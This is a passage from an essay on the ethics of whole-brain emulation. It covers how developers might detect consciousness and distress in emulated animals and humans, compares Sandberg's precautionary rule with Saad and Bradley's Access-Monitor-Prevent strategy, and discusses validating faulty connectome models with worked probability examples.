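A developer could imitate the magnetic pulse by adding a brief current to the neurons in one patch of an emulated human cortex. The second step is harder because the threshold of 0.31 applies to EEG, so the developer would have to calculate the EEG that the simulated activity would have produced. This requires a forward model like the one for the simulated brain scan, but based on electrical currents instead of blood flow. Compressing the spikes of individual neurons would be easier, but the result would be on a different scale, so the 0.31 threshold would not apply.

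The third step could also go wrong. In a living brain, a response has to stand out from constant background activity. A model that is silent without a stimulus, like the fly brain built by Shiu and colleagues, has no such background, so even the weakest activity would count as a response. One could also run two copies from the same saved state with the same random noise, give only one of them the pulse, and subtract one copy's activity from the other's. That would reveal every effect of the pulse, including many too small to detect in a patient, so this version of the test would need its own threshold.

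Wiring faults could raise or lower the score. If inhibition were too weak, the whole cortex might fire together and give a low score. That score could be correct, because people usually lose consciousness during seizures of this kind. Randomly misplaced connections might produce irregular activity and a high score in a network that works nothing like a brain. To check for this, the developer could shuffle the connections in a copy and measure its score. If the shuffled copy also scores above 0.31, the original's score is not good evidence of consciousness.

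Even a correct score would not persuade everyone that the emulation feels anything. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* notes that researchers often justify the index with integrated information theory. A supporter of that theory could trust the score in a patient but dismiss the same score in an emulation running on an ordinary computer.

### Awareness under anaesthesia

Surgical patients often receive a muscle relaxant as well as an anaesthetic. The relaxant paralyses them, so if the anaesthetic fails they cannot show that they are awake. The isolated forearm technique keeps one hand working. *General Anesthesia* describes how the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm before giving the relaxant, to keep the drug out of the forearm. The anaesthetist can then ask the patient to squeeze a hand.

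In a study by Robert Sanders and colleagues, 12 of 260 patients (about 5 per cent) squeezed a hand when asked just after a breathing tube went in, and 5 of the 12 squeezed again to report pain. Other studies have found much higher rates. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, cites a combined analysis of 1,131 patients in which about 35 per cent responded at some point.

Few patients who are aware remember anything afterwards. *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness* reports a rate of awareness with later recall of about 1 in 1,000 when researchers interview patients, and 1 in 19,600 when they wait for patients to come forward. Asking an emulation after a run whether it suffered could also miss most episodes because it may not remember them, especially if its memory circuits were unfinished.

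This forgetting also weakens the calibration of the PCI, because researchers counted sleeping and anaesthetised people as unconscious if they reported no experience on waking. Some may have had experiences and forgotten them. If so, the threshold may be too high, and a score just below it is weaker evidence that someone is unconscious.

Brain monitoring can miss these patients. *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia* describes people who squeezed a hand on command while the EEG from their forehead indicated adequate anaesthesia. One possible reason is that forehead electrodes record mainly from the front of the brain. A developer who monitored only one region of an emulation could miss awareness in the same way.

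### How an aware emulation could fall silent

An ordinary engineering fault could leave an emulation as helpless as a paralysed patient. A scan of the brain alone leaves out the spinal cord, which carries most commands to the limbs. Even in a scan of the whole nervous system, the axons from the motor cortex to the cord are easy to lose because they are so long. If tissue is cut into sections 30 nanometres thick, an axon that runs straight through one centimetre of it crosses about 330,000 sections, and one tracing error can cut it off. Most connections within the cortex are much shorter, so tracing errors could paralyse an emulation while leaving much of its thinking intact.

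The interface between brain and body could also fail. If a developer assigned motor neurons to the wrong muscles, opposing muscles might contract together and hold a limb still. The body might also be unable to perform the movement, as with Eon's fly, which could not flee.

A timing error between the brain model and the body could silence an emulation in a less obvious way. Suppose the brain model advances one millisecond at a time and the body updates every 15 milliseconds. The interface should count all the spikes since the last update. If it checks only whether a neuron is firing in the current millisecond, it will miss 14 out of 15 spikes on average. A motor neuron firing 60 times a second would seem to fire four times a second, perhaps too slowly to move the muscle.

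The emulated brain might also run at the wrong speed compared with the simulated world. If ten seconds pass in the world for every second in the brain, a two-second instruction reaches the brain in a fifth of a second, too fast for anyone to understand. The emulation would then fail a command test even if its outputs worked.

A developer can test for these faults by stimulating the emulated motor cortex to see whether the expected hand moves, and by playing a sound to see whether the auditory cortex responds normally. If either test fails, the emulation's lack of response is not evidence that it is unaware.

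Sometimes a patient's movements are just too weak to notice, which may partly answer Naccache's question. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* reports that software analysing videos of 37 comatose patients detected eye-opening on command 4.1 days earlier than doctors did. In an emulation, the developer can go further and read activity in the motor neurons, or in the planning areas that drive them.

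### Commands for a human, and none for a mouse

A developer could repeat Monti's experiment on an emulated human even if the emulation had no body. Before the scan, the original person could practise both kinds of imagery while researchers recorded their brain activity. The developer could then send questions to the emulation through its auditory nerve, such as whether its father's name was Thomas, and look for the same patterns in its activity.

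The developer could rule out automatic reactions to words by loading a second copy and reversing the code, so that tennis means "no". If both copies understand, they will give the same answers using opposite imagery. Ten correct answers in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand attempts.

Failing the task would mean much less than passing it, because the task requires hearing, language, attention and short-term memory, and an unfinished emulation might lack any of them. A newborn baby would fail it. Awareness may also come and go, so Columbia University Irving Medical Center advises testing patients repeatedly after a brain injury. An emulation whose activity drifts during a run would also need repeated tests.

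An emulated mouse cannot understand a spoken command. If the original mouse had learned to lick when it heard a tone, the emulation's motor cortex might still respond to the tone, but that could be habit. A more demanding test would reward the emulation for changing the activity of a few chosen neurons, which live mice can learn to do without moving. This test would fail if the emulation could not learn or if its reward circuits did not work.

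The PCI is more suitable for a mouse because it requires neither language nor learning. Developers would need to set a new threshold using live mice that were awake, asleep or under anaesthesia. To set it, they would have to assume that awake mice are conscious and deeply anaesthetised mice are not, because mice cannot report their experiences.

### Aware, but in what state?

The PCI score does not indicate valence. Someone having a nightmare and someone having a pleasant dream could both score well above 0.31. Imagining tennis on command shows that a person understands and can concentrate, but not how they feel.

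In 2012 Owen's team asked Scott Routley, a Canadian whom doctors had considered vegetative for 12 years, whether he was in pain, and his brain activity indicated that he was not. A developer could ask an emulated person the same yes-or-no question, along with others about fear, low mood and whether they wanted the run to stop. The answers would be stronger evidence of distress than a pain signature because they could cover bad states that the signature misses.

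The people in the most distress may be the least able to answer. Severe pain makes it hard to concentrate, and the imagery tasks require sustained concentration. An emulation in constant pain might therefore fail a test that it would pass when comfortable. Giving it a simulated painkiller and repeating the test might reveal this, if the drug did not also make it drowsy.

Hawkins argues that doctors should presume unresponsive patients to be conscious and strongly consider pain relief for all of them, whatever the tests find. She also points out that suffering can be emotional as well as physical. A covertly aware patient may be afraid or lonely and has few of the distractions that help other people cope. An emulated person without a body or a world to explore would have even fewer distractions.

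Sedating drugs given for pain can slow a patient's rehabilitation and make signs of recovery harder to see. A developer, unlike a doctor, can pause the emulation while checking its outputs. But if the developer reloads an earlier state and repeats the run without fixing the fault, the emulation could go through the same experience again, still unable to tell anyone.

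## Sandberg's proposal, and Saad and Bradley's

When a team cannot tell whether its emulation is in distress, Sandberg would have the team give the emulation the benefit of the doubt. The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley would let developers create an emulation only if there is some way of knowing what it experiences.

### Assuming the most

Sandberg's rule, which he calls the principle of assuming the most, is that developers should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. An experiment too painful to do on a live mouse may also be too painful to do on an emulated one, according to *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), IEET's summary of one of his talks.

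His main reason, which he gave to Live Science, is that he expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so it is better to be safe than sorry. He also thinks past experience counts for little. Every mind we know of is made of flesh and blood, so people may never have come across suffering software because they have had no chance to.

Sandberg also distrusts the phrase "it's just a simulation". Programmers may think they know everything about a system because they built it, but they have to run it to find out what it does. Once a laboratory has decided that a system doesn't matter morally, its staff have a motive not to reconsider, because reversing the decision would mean more work and more arguments.

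Sandberg judges models by more than their size. He worries about CyberChild, a simulated infant with only 21 neurons in each brain region. He considers it more like an organism than Spaun is, because it has many connected regions. Spaun has 2.5 million neurons and solves problems, but it has almost no body.

Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that, besides painkillers, Sandberg wants virtual animals to have a good quality of life, with a simulated body and a world that isn't too boring. He accepts that some experiments might need a fully working animal emulation that can suffer, where painkillers would defeat the purpose.

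The protection the rule gives depends on how people treat the original animal. Ars Technica notes that even the strictest laboratory standards put few restrictions on work with invertebrates, so an emulated fly would gain very little. Emulated mice might not gain much more, since the main American animal welfare law excludes rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most, as Chomanski (2022) points out in *Sims and Vulnerability*. The rule therefore makes more sense as a guide to how developers ought to treat an animal than as a promise of equal treatment under existing law.

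### Crude models and faulty ones

Critics can object that the rule protects models far too crude to need it. Shiu's fly brain model is built from a real connectome, but it is silent between stimuli and cannot learn. Under the rule, an equally crude mouse model would have to be treated with the same care as a mouse, which could delay research that might spare live animals.

The burden could be much greater with human emulations. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's warning that if it is wrong to let a human patient die, it is also wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories might end up looking after many emulated "patients" that use a lot of resources and have no realistic hope of a cure.

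The best reply is that the rule is only a default. Sandberg told Ars Technica that developers should treat an emulation as the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence". He said, for example, that if the electrical activity inside the model looks nothing like the real animal's, the simulation is probably not close. Shiu's silent model clearly fails that comparison.

This answers the objection about crude models, but it could also excuse developers from caring about faulty ones. An emulation with abnormal activity differs from a healthy animal, but it might still feel something. Sandberg seems to recognise this difficulty when he discusses seizures. He thinks seizure-like activity would probably mean there was no consciousness, but would be "closer to something that might be worrisome". He is right to worry, because people often stay conscious during a seizure that affects only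 part of the brain.

The rule as worded can also protect too little. A healthy mouse resting in its cage is not in pain, but a copy with a faulty pain circuit might be, and would then have a mental property that the original lacked. Sandberg did foresee this kind of accident, telling Live Science that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after.

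The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the same point more forcefully in 2003. He compared the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had deliberately engineered with cognitive and emotional deficits. The machines would suffer from their deficits, and nobody would represent them on an ethics committee. Metzinger wants a ban on research into artificial consciousness. Chomanski, who reviews this and similar arguments, adds that researchers who cannot tell when a system has become conscious would not know there was any suffering to stop.

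Under a safer version of Sandberg's rule, developers would assume that an emulated mouse could be in any state a real mouse can be in, including the states of injured and sick mice.

Even then, the rule would set only one figure in the calculation, the probability that the emulation can feel. In the earlier worked example, a one-in-five chance that it could feel put the probability of distress at 9 per cent, just too low for the cautious team to pause. Under Sandberg's rule, the team would use the same figure for the emulation as for a live mouse. If the team was 90 per cent sure that mice can feel, the probability of distress would be 42 per cent, and it would pause. But both results also depend on how well the indicator works in a model that may be faulty, and the rule does not make the indicator more reliable.

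### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Saad and Bradley want to prevent digital suffering, by which they mean experiences that feel bad and that we have at least some moral reason not to cause. They fear there could be an enormous amount of it, and that digital minds might be capable of worse suffering than any animal.

They don't think that existing methods can detect it. Nobody knows which theory of consciousness is correct, and suffering does not always show in behaviour. Examining a computer's circuits reveals no more about its feelings than looking at neurons reveals about an animal's. Their strategy is called Access, Monitor, Prevent, and it works like this:

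1. Access: create an advanced digital system only if there is a way to know what its experiences are like. "Advanced" means that the system is a serious candidate for being conscious, though Saad and Bradley leave the exact boundary open.
2. Monitor: work out which functional states the system is likely to enter when it runs. A functional state is one defined by its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of.
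3. Prevent: keep the system out of any state that has the functional markers of suffering. These are indicators in a broad sense, and they include reports, behaviour and any neural patterns that science has linked to suffering or will link to it later.

Access depends on a "functional connectedness test". A system passes if a series of small changes could turn it into a normally functioning human without altering its functional organisation at any point. The changes only have to be possible under the laws of nature, and the human does not have to be a real person. The organisation has to match at whatever level of detail determines what the system can do, which might be single neurons or something finer or coarser.

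"Normally functioning" here covers only conscious, rational adults who have no cognitive impairment or psychiatric disorder, are not on drugs and have no technology altering their minds.

### The dancing qualia argument

The test relies on an argument that Saad and Bradley take from Chalmers. It resembles his story about the surgeon who replaces neurons with chips, but here the person's qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks) change instead of fading.

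In one thought experiment, a person looks at a red apple while scientists replace the neurons in the person's brain, one at a time, with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. If the finished silicon brain would see the apple as green, the colour must change at some point during the replacement, and the scientists could switch back and forth across that point. The apple would look red, then green, then red again to the person. Yet the person would calmly say that they were still looking at a red apple, because the chips send the same signals as the neurons.

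Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A gradual series of changes that preserve function connects the digital system to a normally functioning human.
2. The digital system is itself a normally functioning cognitive system.
3. If its experiences were very different from the human's, then somewhere in the series a normally functioning system could have experiences that flipped back and forth without its noticing.
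4. It is implausible that a normally functioning system could fail to notice this.
5. So if the digital system is conscious, its experiences are probably similar to the human's.

Saad and Bradley count a series as gradual if no step replaces more than 10 per cent of the system. A larger replacement might destroy one subject and create another, in which case no single subject would have lived through the change and failed to notice it.

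The size of the steps also limits what the argument can rule out. Swapping one neuron out of 86 billion would presumably change the experience too little for anyone to notice, so the scientists need to switch a larger block. Suppose that ten blocks make up the whole brain. If D is the total difference between the human's experience and the digital system's, and dₖ is the difference that block k makes, then

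D ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀

At least one block must therefore make a difference of D/10 or more. If the human feels no pain and the silicon brain feels pain of 10 out of 10, switching some block would change the pain by at least one point, which an attentive person should notice. If the silicon brain's pain is only 2 out of 10, every switch might change it by only 0.2. So the argument rules out agony much more convincingly than it rules out a constant mild ache. Saad and Bradley accept that it shows only that the two sets of experiences are not very different, but they consider this enough for their purpose.

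It seems implausible that the person in the story would miss the flips, because they are already looking at the apple. People can overlook large changes in a picture if the screen goes blank for a moment between the two versions, but they usually see the change once they know where to look. Saad and Bradley also argue that if beings could function just like us but be hopelessly wrong about their own experiences, we would be lucky that evolution produced us instead of them.

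The argument does not show that the digital system is conscious. It also conflicts with the usual form of integrated information theory, under which experience depends on the hardware. Saad and Bradley treat this conflict as another reason to reject the theory, but its supporters will see it as a reason to reject the argument.

The argument also does not cover every functional duplicate of a person. Saad and Bradley give the example of a duplicate made of antimatter. Scientists could not gradually swap its parts into a human brain, because matter and antimatter destroy each other. The argument therefore does not rule out that the duplicate might feel pain where the human feels pleasure. It would cover an emulation only if a series of gradual replacements could lead all the way from neurons to a program on a computer. Saad and Bradley cite Chalmers for reasons to think that it could.

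### Emulation and the missing pain centre

Most ways of building a digital mind would fail the test. Programs made of hand-written rules do not have the functional organisation of a human brain, and a machine-learning system would be very unlikely to develop it by chance. A brain emulation is designed to copy that organisation, so Saad and Bradley think their strategy gives people a moral reason to prefer emulation to other ways of building a digital mind.

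For the same reason, Saad and Bradley would not let developers simply remove an emulation's "pain centre", though Sandberg has suggested leaving out pain systems. An emulation without one would no longer match a normally functioning human, so the argument could not be used to infer how it felt. Removing it might not even stop the pain, since pain can remain unpleasant after extensive brain damage.

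Developers could instead protect the emulation from harmful stimuli, or change how it processes them without breaking its connection to a normal human. Saad and Bradley also consider extending the test to humans who have taken drugs. An accurately simulated dose of morphine would then be acceptable, because people on morphine can say how they feel.

Some of their other suggestions would allow more drastic changes, such as creating an artificial form of pain asymbolia or shifting the whole scale of feeling so that even the worst stimulus was mildly pleasant. To do this safely, developers would need to know which circuits produce the unpleasantness of pain, and the evidence from mice and brain-damaged patients suggests that nobody knows this yet.

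### Applying the test to an unfinished emulation

The argument works only if the system functions normally, and an emulation in development may not. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, or that they can move a paralysed arm. It would not be surprising if a faulty emulation similarly failed to notice that its experience kept changing.

The strict version of the strategy rules out creating the emulation. But developers find many faults only by running the model. Saad and Bradley recognise that building a system to test whether it passes would break their own rule, so they want developers to verify it in theory first, using neuroscience, biochemistry and computer modelling. They are optimistic that such methods will exist by the time human emulations are possible. Minnick and colleagues' fly model gives less reason for optimism, because its runaway activity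 appeared when they ran it.

Saad and Bradley propose several ways to relax the test, mostly to allow more capable or less vulnerable digital minds. One is to include people who do not function normally, such as savants with extraordinary memories, as long as others can find out what these people experience. This might cover an emulation with a fault that resembles a known medical condition, but it would not cover one with an error that no patient has had, such as a class of neurons that excites its targets when it should inhibit them.

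Saad and Bradley also consider accepting a looser match, or a match only in limited circumstances such as playing chess. Developers would have to check that the dancing qualia argument still worked for the weaker standard, and the paper leaves open how far they could weaken it. A limited match would be risky for detecting distress, because an emulation could behave like the original at rest but very differently when something hurt it.

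Another option is to build each new system by slightly modifying an approved one, for instance by adding 1 per cent more memory. Seventy rounds would double the memory. However, this requires an approved system to start from, which a team working on its first emulation doesn't have.

The last option is to allow an emulation some suffering if its life is worth living, it benefits from the suffering, and there is also a wider benefit. A test run after which the developers delete the faulty version would hardly meet those conditions. None of these changes makes the argument work for an emulation with unknown faults.

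A mouse cannot be turned into a human through a series of changes that preserve function, so the strict rule forbids any mouse emulation that is a serious candidate for being conscious. Saad and Bradley mention in a note that the test might be extended to include animals, but they leave this to future research.

The argument would be hard to extend to animals. It is persuasive because, if its conclusion were false, a rational person would be sincerely and badly wrong about their own experience, but a mouse makes no claims about what it sees or feels. One could argue instead that a mouse's pain could not come and go without affecting which chamber it preferred. Even if that is right, the test could show at most that an emulated mouse feels whatever a live mouse feels. Saad and Bradley say that applying the test to people whose experiences are inaccessible is pointless, and a fly's experiences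 are surely less accessible than any human's.

A team that followed the strict rule would therefore have to skip animals and make its first emulation a human. Sandberg expects developers to begin with animals, which seems wiser if early emulations are likely to be faulty. But he agrees that researchers could ask a human emulation, unlike an animal one, whether it was conscious and in pain.

The monitoring step also has a weakness, because it relies on Saad and Bradley's assumption that people do not suffer unless functional markers of suffering are present. This assumption is false for the known markers, since brain signatures miss many people with lasting pain, and some patients who seem unresponsive are aware. It may be true if "markers" means every process that accompanies suffering, even undiscovered ones, but no one can monitor an unknown process.

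In another note, Saad and Bradley offer a stricter rule that deals with much of this problem. Developers would let a system enter only those states that clearly indicate an absence of suffering. A blank or confusing result would then be a reason to stop, whereas the original rule would let the run continue. They think the stricter rule is morally better. It could still fail if a fault produced the signs of contentment, for example by leaving a reward circuit permanently active.

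They also suggest some principles for judging unfamiliar experiences. One is that an experience made up of just two neutral experiences, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, does not involve suffering. Developers should apply this carefully, because neutral experiences can together cause an unpleasant one. In motion sickness, for example, seeing the world move and feeling that one's body is still can each be neutral, but together they can make a person sick. The nausea is a further experience, so it doesn't contradict the principle, but a developer who checked only vision and balance would miss it. An emulation with a badly synchronised body might have this problem.

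### The first day of organised activity

Suppose a team is building a mouse emulation that has produced only silence or noise for weeks. Then slow waves of activity spread across its cortex, much as they do in a sleeping mouse.

Under Sandberg's rule, the team should compare the waves with recordings from live mice. If the two match well, the team should start treating the emulation as a mouse. It would give the emulation a working body and suitable surroundings before waking it, and a simulated painkiller before any test that would hurt a live animal. If the activity looked more like a seizure, Sandberg would probably doubt that the emulation was conscious, but the team would have good reason to pause and look for the fault. If the waves were nothing like a mouse's, work could continue as before.

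Saad and Bradley's strict rule would have stopped the team earlier. If a mouse emulation is a serious candidate for being conscious, the team should not have created it, and organised activity makes it a stronger candidate. The rule would also require the team to stop the run permanently. A human emulation could continue only if the team had already shown in theory that it would function normally, and an unfinished one would not qualify.

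Both rules allow pausing on that first day, at least until the team has examined the activity. Pausing has little downside, because the team can save the emulation's state and resume later, and the emulation presumably feels nothing in between. The rules differ on whether to restart it. Sandberg would allow the team to continue with precautions, but those precautions might not work in a faulty model. Saad and Bradley would avoid that risk by giving up animal emulation, at least until someone extends their test to animals. Developers then could not learn from simpler brains how faults affect the signs of distress before attempting a human emulation.

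## A worm's brain model in a fly's body, and the problem of validation

Sandberg's rule requires developers to compare an emulation with the live animal, and Saad and Bradley's requires the emulation to function normally. Movement is the easiest thing to compare. In 2026 a team at the University of Washington made a simulated fly walk with a model of a worm's brain, which showed that comparing movement can prove little.

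### The digital sphinx

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a brain model from the connectome of *C. elegans*, a legless worm with 302 neurons. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. They joined this model to a physical model of a fly's body, with 42 motors in its six legs and 148 sensors that report the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles are changing.

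The links between brain and body made no biological sense. Each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons received a random mixture of the fly's sensor signals, regardless of whether that neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or movement. An artificial neural network called a decoder turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's joints. The team trained only the decoder, using trial and error, to make the legs move like those of real walking flies.

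The simulated fly walked with lifelike joint angles and leg coordination, even though worms move by wriggling and a fly uses more neurons to drive its legs than a worm has in its whole body. Brunton and colleagues say the result shows nothing about either animal. They think the connectome only supplied activity varied enough for the decoder to use, and that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

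As with the virtual rat, a decoder trained on injured animals would presumably produce a limp, whatever the worm's neurons were doing. The preprint appeared two weeks after Eon announced its fly. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia says in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that a random network might make Eon's fly walk too.

*eLife* published three reviews alongside *The digital sphinx*, and all three reviewers valued the warning but wanted more evidence. One pointed out that the team had never tested its claim about random networks, and suggested shuffling the worm's connections or replacing them. The other two suspected that walking was an unusually easy task, because a worm's nervous system also produces rhythms that the decoder may have used. Steering by sight might have been much harder to fake.

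One of them also asked how the team would have recognised a bad model if they had not already known it was bad. If the simulation had contained a fly's brain with sensible connections to its senses, the walk would not have revealed any fault.

### Why testing for distress may require causing it

The developers of an emulated mouse would face the same problem with its pain circuits, and trying to solve it leads them in a circle:

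1. An indicator of distress is trustworthy only if the emulation is faithful in the circuits that produce distress and in those that produce the indicator.
2. To show that these circuits are faithful, developers have to check that they respond to harm as a live mouse's circuits do.
3. The direct way to check is to simulate an injury, which may cause distress if the emulation can feel.
4. Developers may therefore have to cause distress before they have a reliable way of detecting it.

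The check is most likely to hurt an emulation that passes, because its responses are the most like a mouse's. An emulation that fails might still feel distress, since a faulty circuit could produce it in an unusual way.

Developing the grimace scale also required hurting mice, but healthy mice are alike enough for the results to apply to other mice. An emulation in development changes with every correction, and a small correction can matter a great deal. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained models of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. The models remembered a direction to within two degrees. Changing every connection strength by 1 per cent raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. The models also failed on a second version of the same fly's wiring that differed mainly in keeping some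 weak connections.

These models were unusually delicate, and training them with random noise made them more robust but less accurate. Still, developers could not assume that a pain circuit they had checked in one version of an emulation would work the same way in the next, so they might have to repeat the painful test after each revision.

### An alarm from a model that may be faulty

Suppose an emulation has a 20 per cent chance of being in distress and, independently, a 30 per cent chance of being faithful. In a faithful model, the indicator appears in 90 per cent of distressed runs and 5 per cent of the others. In a faulty model, it appears in 40 per cent of both, so it provides no information about distress.

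The developers don't know which kind of model they have, so they need to average over the two:

P(alarm if distressed) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

P(alarm if not distressed) = 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.295

P(distress after an alarm) = (0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.295) ≈ 0.32

If they knew the model was faithful, the alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 18 and would raise the probability of distress to 82 per cent. With only a 30 per cent chance that the model is faithful, the ratio falls to about 1.9. The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring, because it lowers the probability to 14 per cent instead of 3.

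In 1,000 such runs there would be 346 alarms, 280 of them from faulty models. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a fault from 70 to 81 per cent. Developers who respond by looking for a fault would often be right to do so, but finding one would not rule out distress.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because a fault might cause distress. Linssen and Koene (2025) warn in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including some that do not exist in nature. Suppose 26 per cent of faulty models and 6 per cent of faithful ones are in distress, which keeps the overall figure at 20 per cent.

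| Assumption | Probability of distress after an alarm | Probability of distress without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The model is certainly faithful | 82% | 3% |
| 30% chance that it is faithful; faults do not affect distress | 32% | 14% |
| 30% chance that it is faithful; faults make distress more common | 29% | 16% |

In the last row, 182 of every 200 distressed runs occur in faulty models, where the indicator is useless. The test result should therefore change a team's beliefs very little, although the team may still have to decide whether to stop the run.

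### How different faults mislead

The example treats all faults alike, but real faults distort indicators in different ways. The fly model with the runaway loop in its smell pathway, built by Minnick and colleagues, had several such faults.

**Runaway excitation** can make a neural indicator useless while behaviour looks normal. In the fly model, a weak input was enough to start the loop, and two quite different smells then activated almost the same cells. A similar loop in a pain circuit would permanently trigger any indicator based on lasting activity. As with the simulated brain scan, an indicator based on a change after an injury might miss the pain. Yet the faulty fly seemed healthy, finding 95 per cent of the smell sources when Minnick and colleagues tested it in nine arenas with walls and smells.

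Runaway activity may also be distressing, since some epileptic seizures cause intense fear. *Ictal fear of death with preserved context dependent speech and postictal amnesia* (2026) describes a patient who cried out during seizures that he was about to die. He spoke coherently, using only English with hospital staff but both English and Urdu with his mother, and later remembered nothing. Doctors usually link such fear to the amygdala, but *Occipital Lobe Epilepsy With Ictal Fear* (2018) reports a seizure in which electrodes in the brain recorded no amygdala activation during the fear, so an alarm that monitored only the amygdala would have missed it.

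Wrong synapse signs can reverse an indicator. If cells that should end a pain response prolong it instead, both neural activity and behaviour may suggest pain long after the cause has gone. A sign error between the pain circuit and the face could instead relax the emulation's face whenever something hurt it. Its pain neurons would still fire, so a neural indicator might detect pain that the face didn't show.

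Minnick and colleagues could compare the predicted transmitter with independent evidence for 60,448 of the neurons in their model, and the prediction gave the wrong sign for 2,732 of them. Correcting all of these errors still left 42 per cent of the Kenyon cells active, far more than in a live fly. Developers could therefore correct every error they knew about and still have a runaway circuit.

**Missing neuromodulators** mostly affect slower changes. *A connectome is not enough* (Scheffer and Meinertzhagen, 2021) gives the example of SIFamide, a signalling molecule involved in sleep and sexual behaviour. Only four neurons in the fly are thought to release it, but its receptors are everywhere, so it probably spreads through the brain without synapses. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) found a dense network of such "wireless" signals in the worm. *Neural signal propagation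 atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) reports that signals in the living worm differ from predictions based on its anatomy, partly because of this wireless signalling. The digital sphinx modelled only synapses, so it may not have been a good model even of a worm's brain.

An emulation without these chemicals might pull its paw away from heat normally but then stay in pain too long, or never develop the low mood that a live animal would. Both kinds of indicator would then match the live animal's in a short test but not in a long one.

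Neuromodulators also help set a brain's background activity, which can reverse its response to a stimulus. When Minnick and colleagues stimulated a group of threat-related neurons in a fly, it slowed down if its smell receptors were active and sped up if they were silent. An observer who took slowing or freezing as a sign of fear would reach opposite conclusions in the two cases.

Observers who rely on behaviour can miss distress if an emulation lacks working connections to its motor neurons. In the fly model, stimulating visual neurons that detect approaching objects made the giant fibre, the main escape neuron, fire about 45 times a second, but the motor neuron that should have made the fly jump did not fire. In live flies, the two cells are joined partly by gap junctions, which the scan did not capture. Adding a connection equivalent to 208 synapses on each side by hand made the motor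 neuron fire after every giant fibre spike. Before this repair, the absence of a jump would have misled observers who did not also record from the giant fibre.

### Testing harmless behaviour

Developers can learn a lot about a model's fidelity without hurting it. Linssen and Koene propose a large set of tests that compare an emulated person with the original. Some compare neural activity, such as how often and how regularly neurons fire and how strongly they influence one another. Others measure behaviour, including planning, language, movement and the recall of personal memories. The emulation should match the original rather than score as high as possible, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

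Linssen and Koene want each test to be reliable (it gives consistent results) and valid (it measures what it is supposed to measure). Some checks are easy in software. For example, time steps that are too long can make simulated neurons fire together artificially, and developers can detect this by repeating the run with shorter steps. But they call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for assessing fidelity. Their examples extend to mystical experiences but do not include pain.

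The digital sphinx shows that some harmless behaviours make poor tests. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, looked for better ones in models of two flies' leg circuits. They did not train any of the connections, and they compared each model with 30 rewired versions. Many of the rewired networks produced rhythms as strong as the real one's, which supports the reviewers' suspicion that rhythm is easy. The real wiring did better at making opposing muscles take turns, which the team measured as

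S = average of −correlation(extensor activity, flexor activity)

The average covers 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups, and pairs with too little activity count as zero. Perfect alternation gives a score of 1. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired versions scored 0.14 and 0.08. When the team swapped inputs between opposing muscles, the alternation disappeared but the rhythm remained. Coordination is therefore a much better test than rhythm of whether the leg wiring is right.

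The way a connectome is shuffled for comparison can also change the result. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) let simulated animals evolve for 600 generations with either a simplified fly connectome or a shuffled one. The shuffled networks became better at finding food. Ordinary shuffling had sent nearly 11 per cent of the smell receptors' output straight to neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012 per cent in the fly. When Park shuffled only the connections in between, the advantage almost vanished. A shuffled pain circuit might gain a similar shortcut from injury receptors to the neurons that command escape, and so react more strongly than the faithful model it was meant to check.

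Trained models are harder to judge. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reports that a controller built on the fly's connectome moved a virtual body better than controllers built on random or rewired networks. But *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the apparent advantage of real wiring in a trained visual model largely disappeared under stricter comparisons.

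Minnick and colleagues' fly found smells without being trained to, and rewiring its brain cut its success rate from 95 to 18 per cent. This is good evidence that the wiring mattered, even though the smell circuit was badly faulty. The team discovered the fault through a learning test. Flies given a punishment signal along with a smell later avoided the smell, but so did flies given the signal alone. The avoidance therefore did not show that the flies had learned to link the two. After the team repaired the circuit, only flies given both together learned to avoid the smell. Developers could test for the same fault with a reward instead, which is less likely to cause distress.

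Suppose that 90 per cent of faithful models and 30 per cent of faulty ones pass a harmless test. In the worked example, passing would raise the probability that a model is faithful from 30 to 56 per cent. The probability of distress would then be 46 per cent if the distress alarm went off and 9 per cent if it did not.

This assumes that the test covers the circuits that matter for distress. Learning which chamber contains sugar tests an emulated mouse's memory and reward circuits, which King's test for ongoing pain also needs, but not its pain pathway. How well the mouse walks is even less relevant to whether it feels pain.

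### Replaying recordings and testing parts

Existing recordings of animals in pain could help check the pain pathway without hurting more animals. Corder's team, for instance, recorded amygdala neurons in mice while pricking their paws. Developers could feed recorded sensory signals into the emulation and compare its neural activity with the mouse's. But replaying an injury through a complete emulation might hurt it as much as a new injury would.

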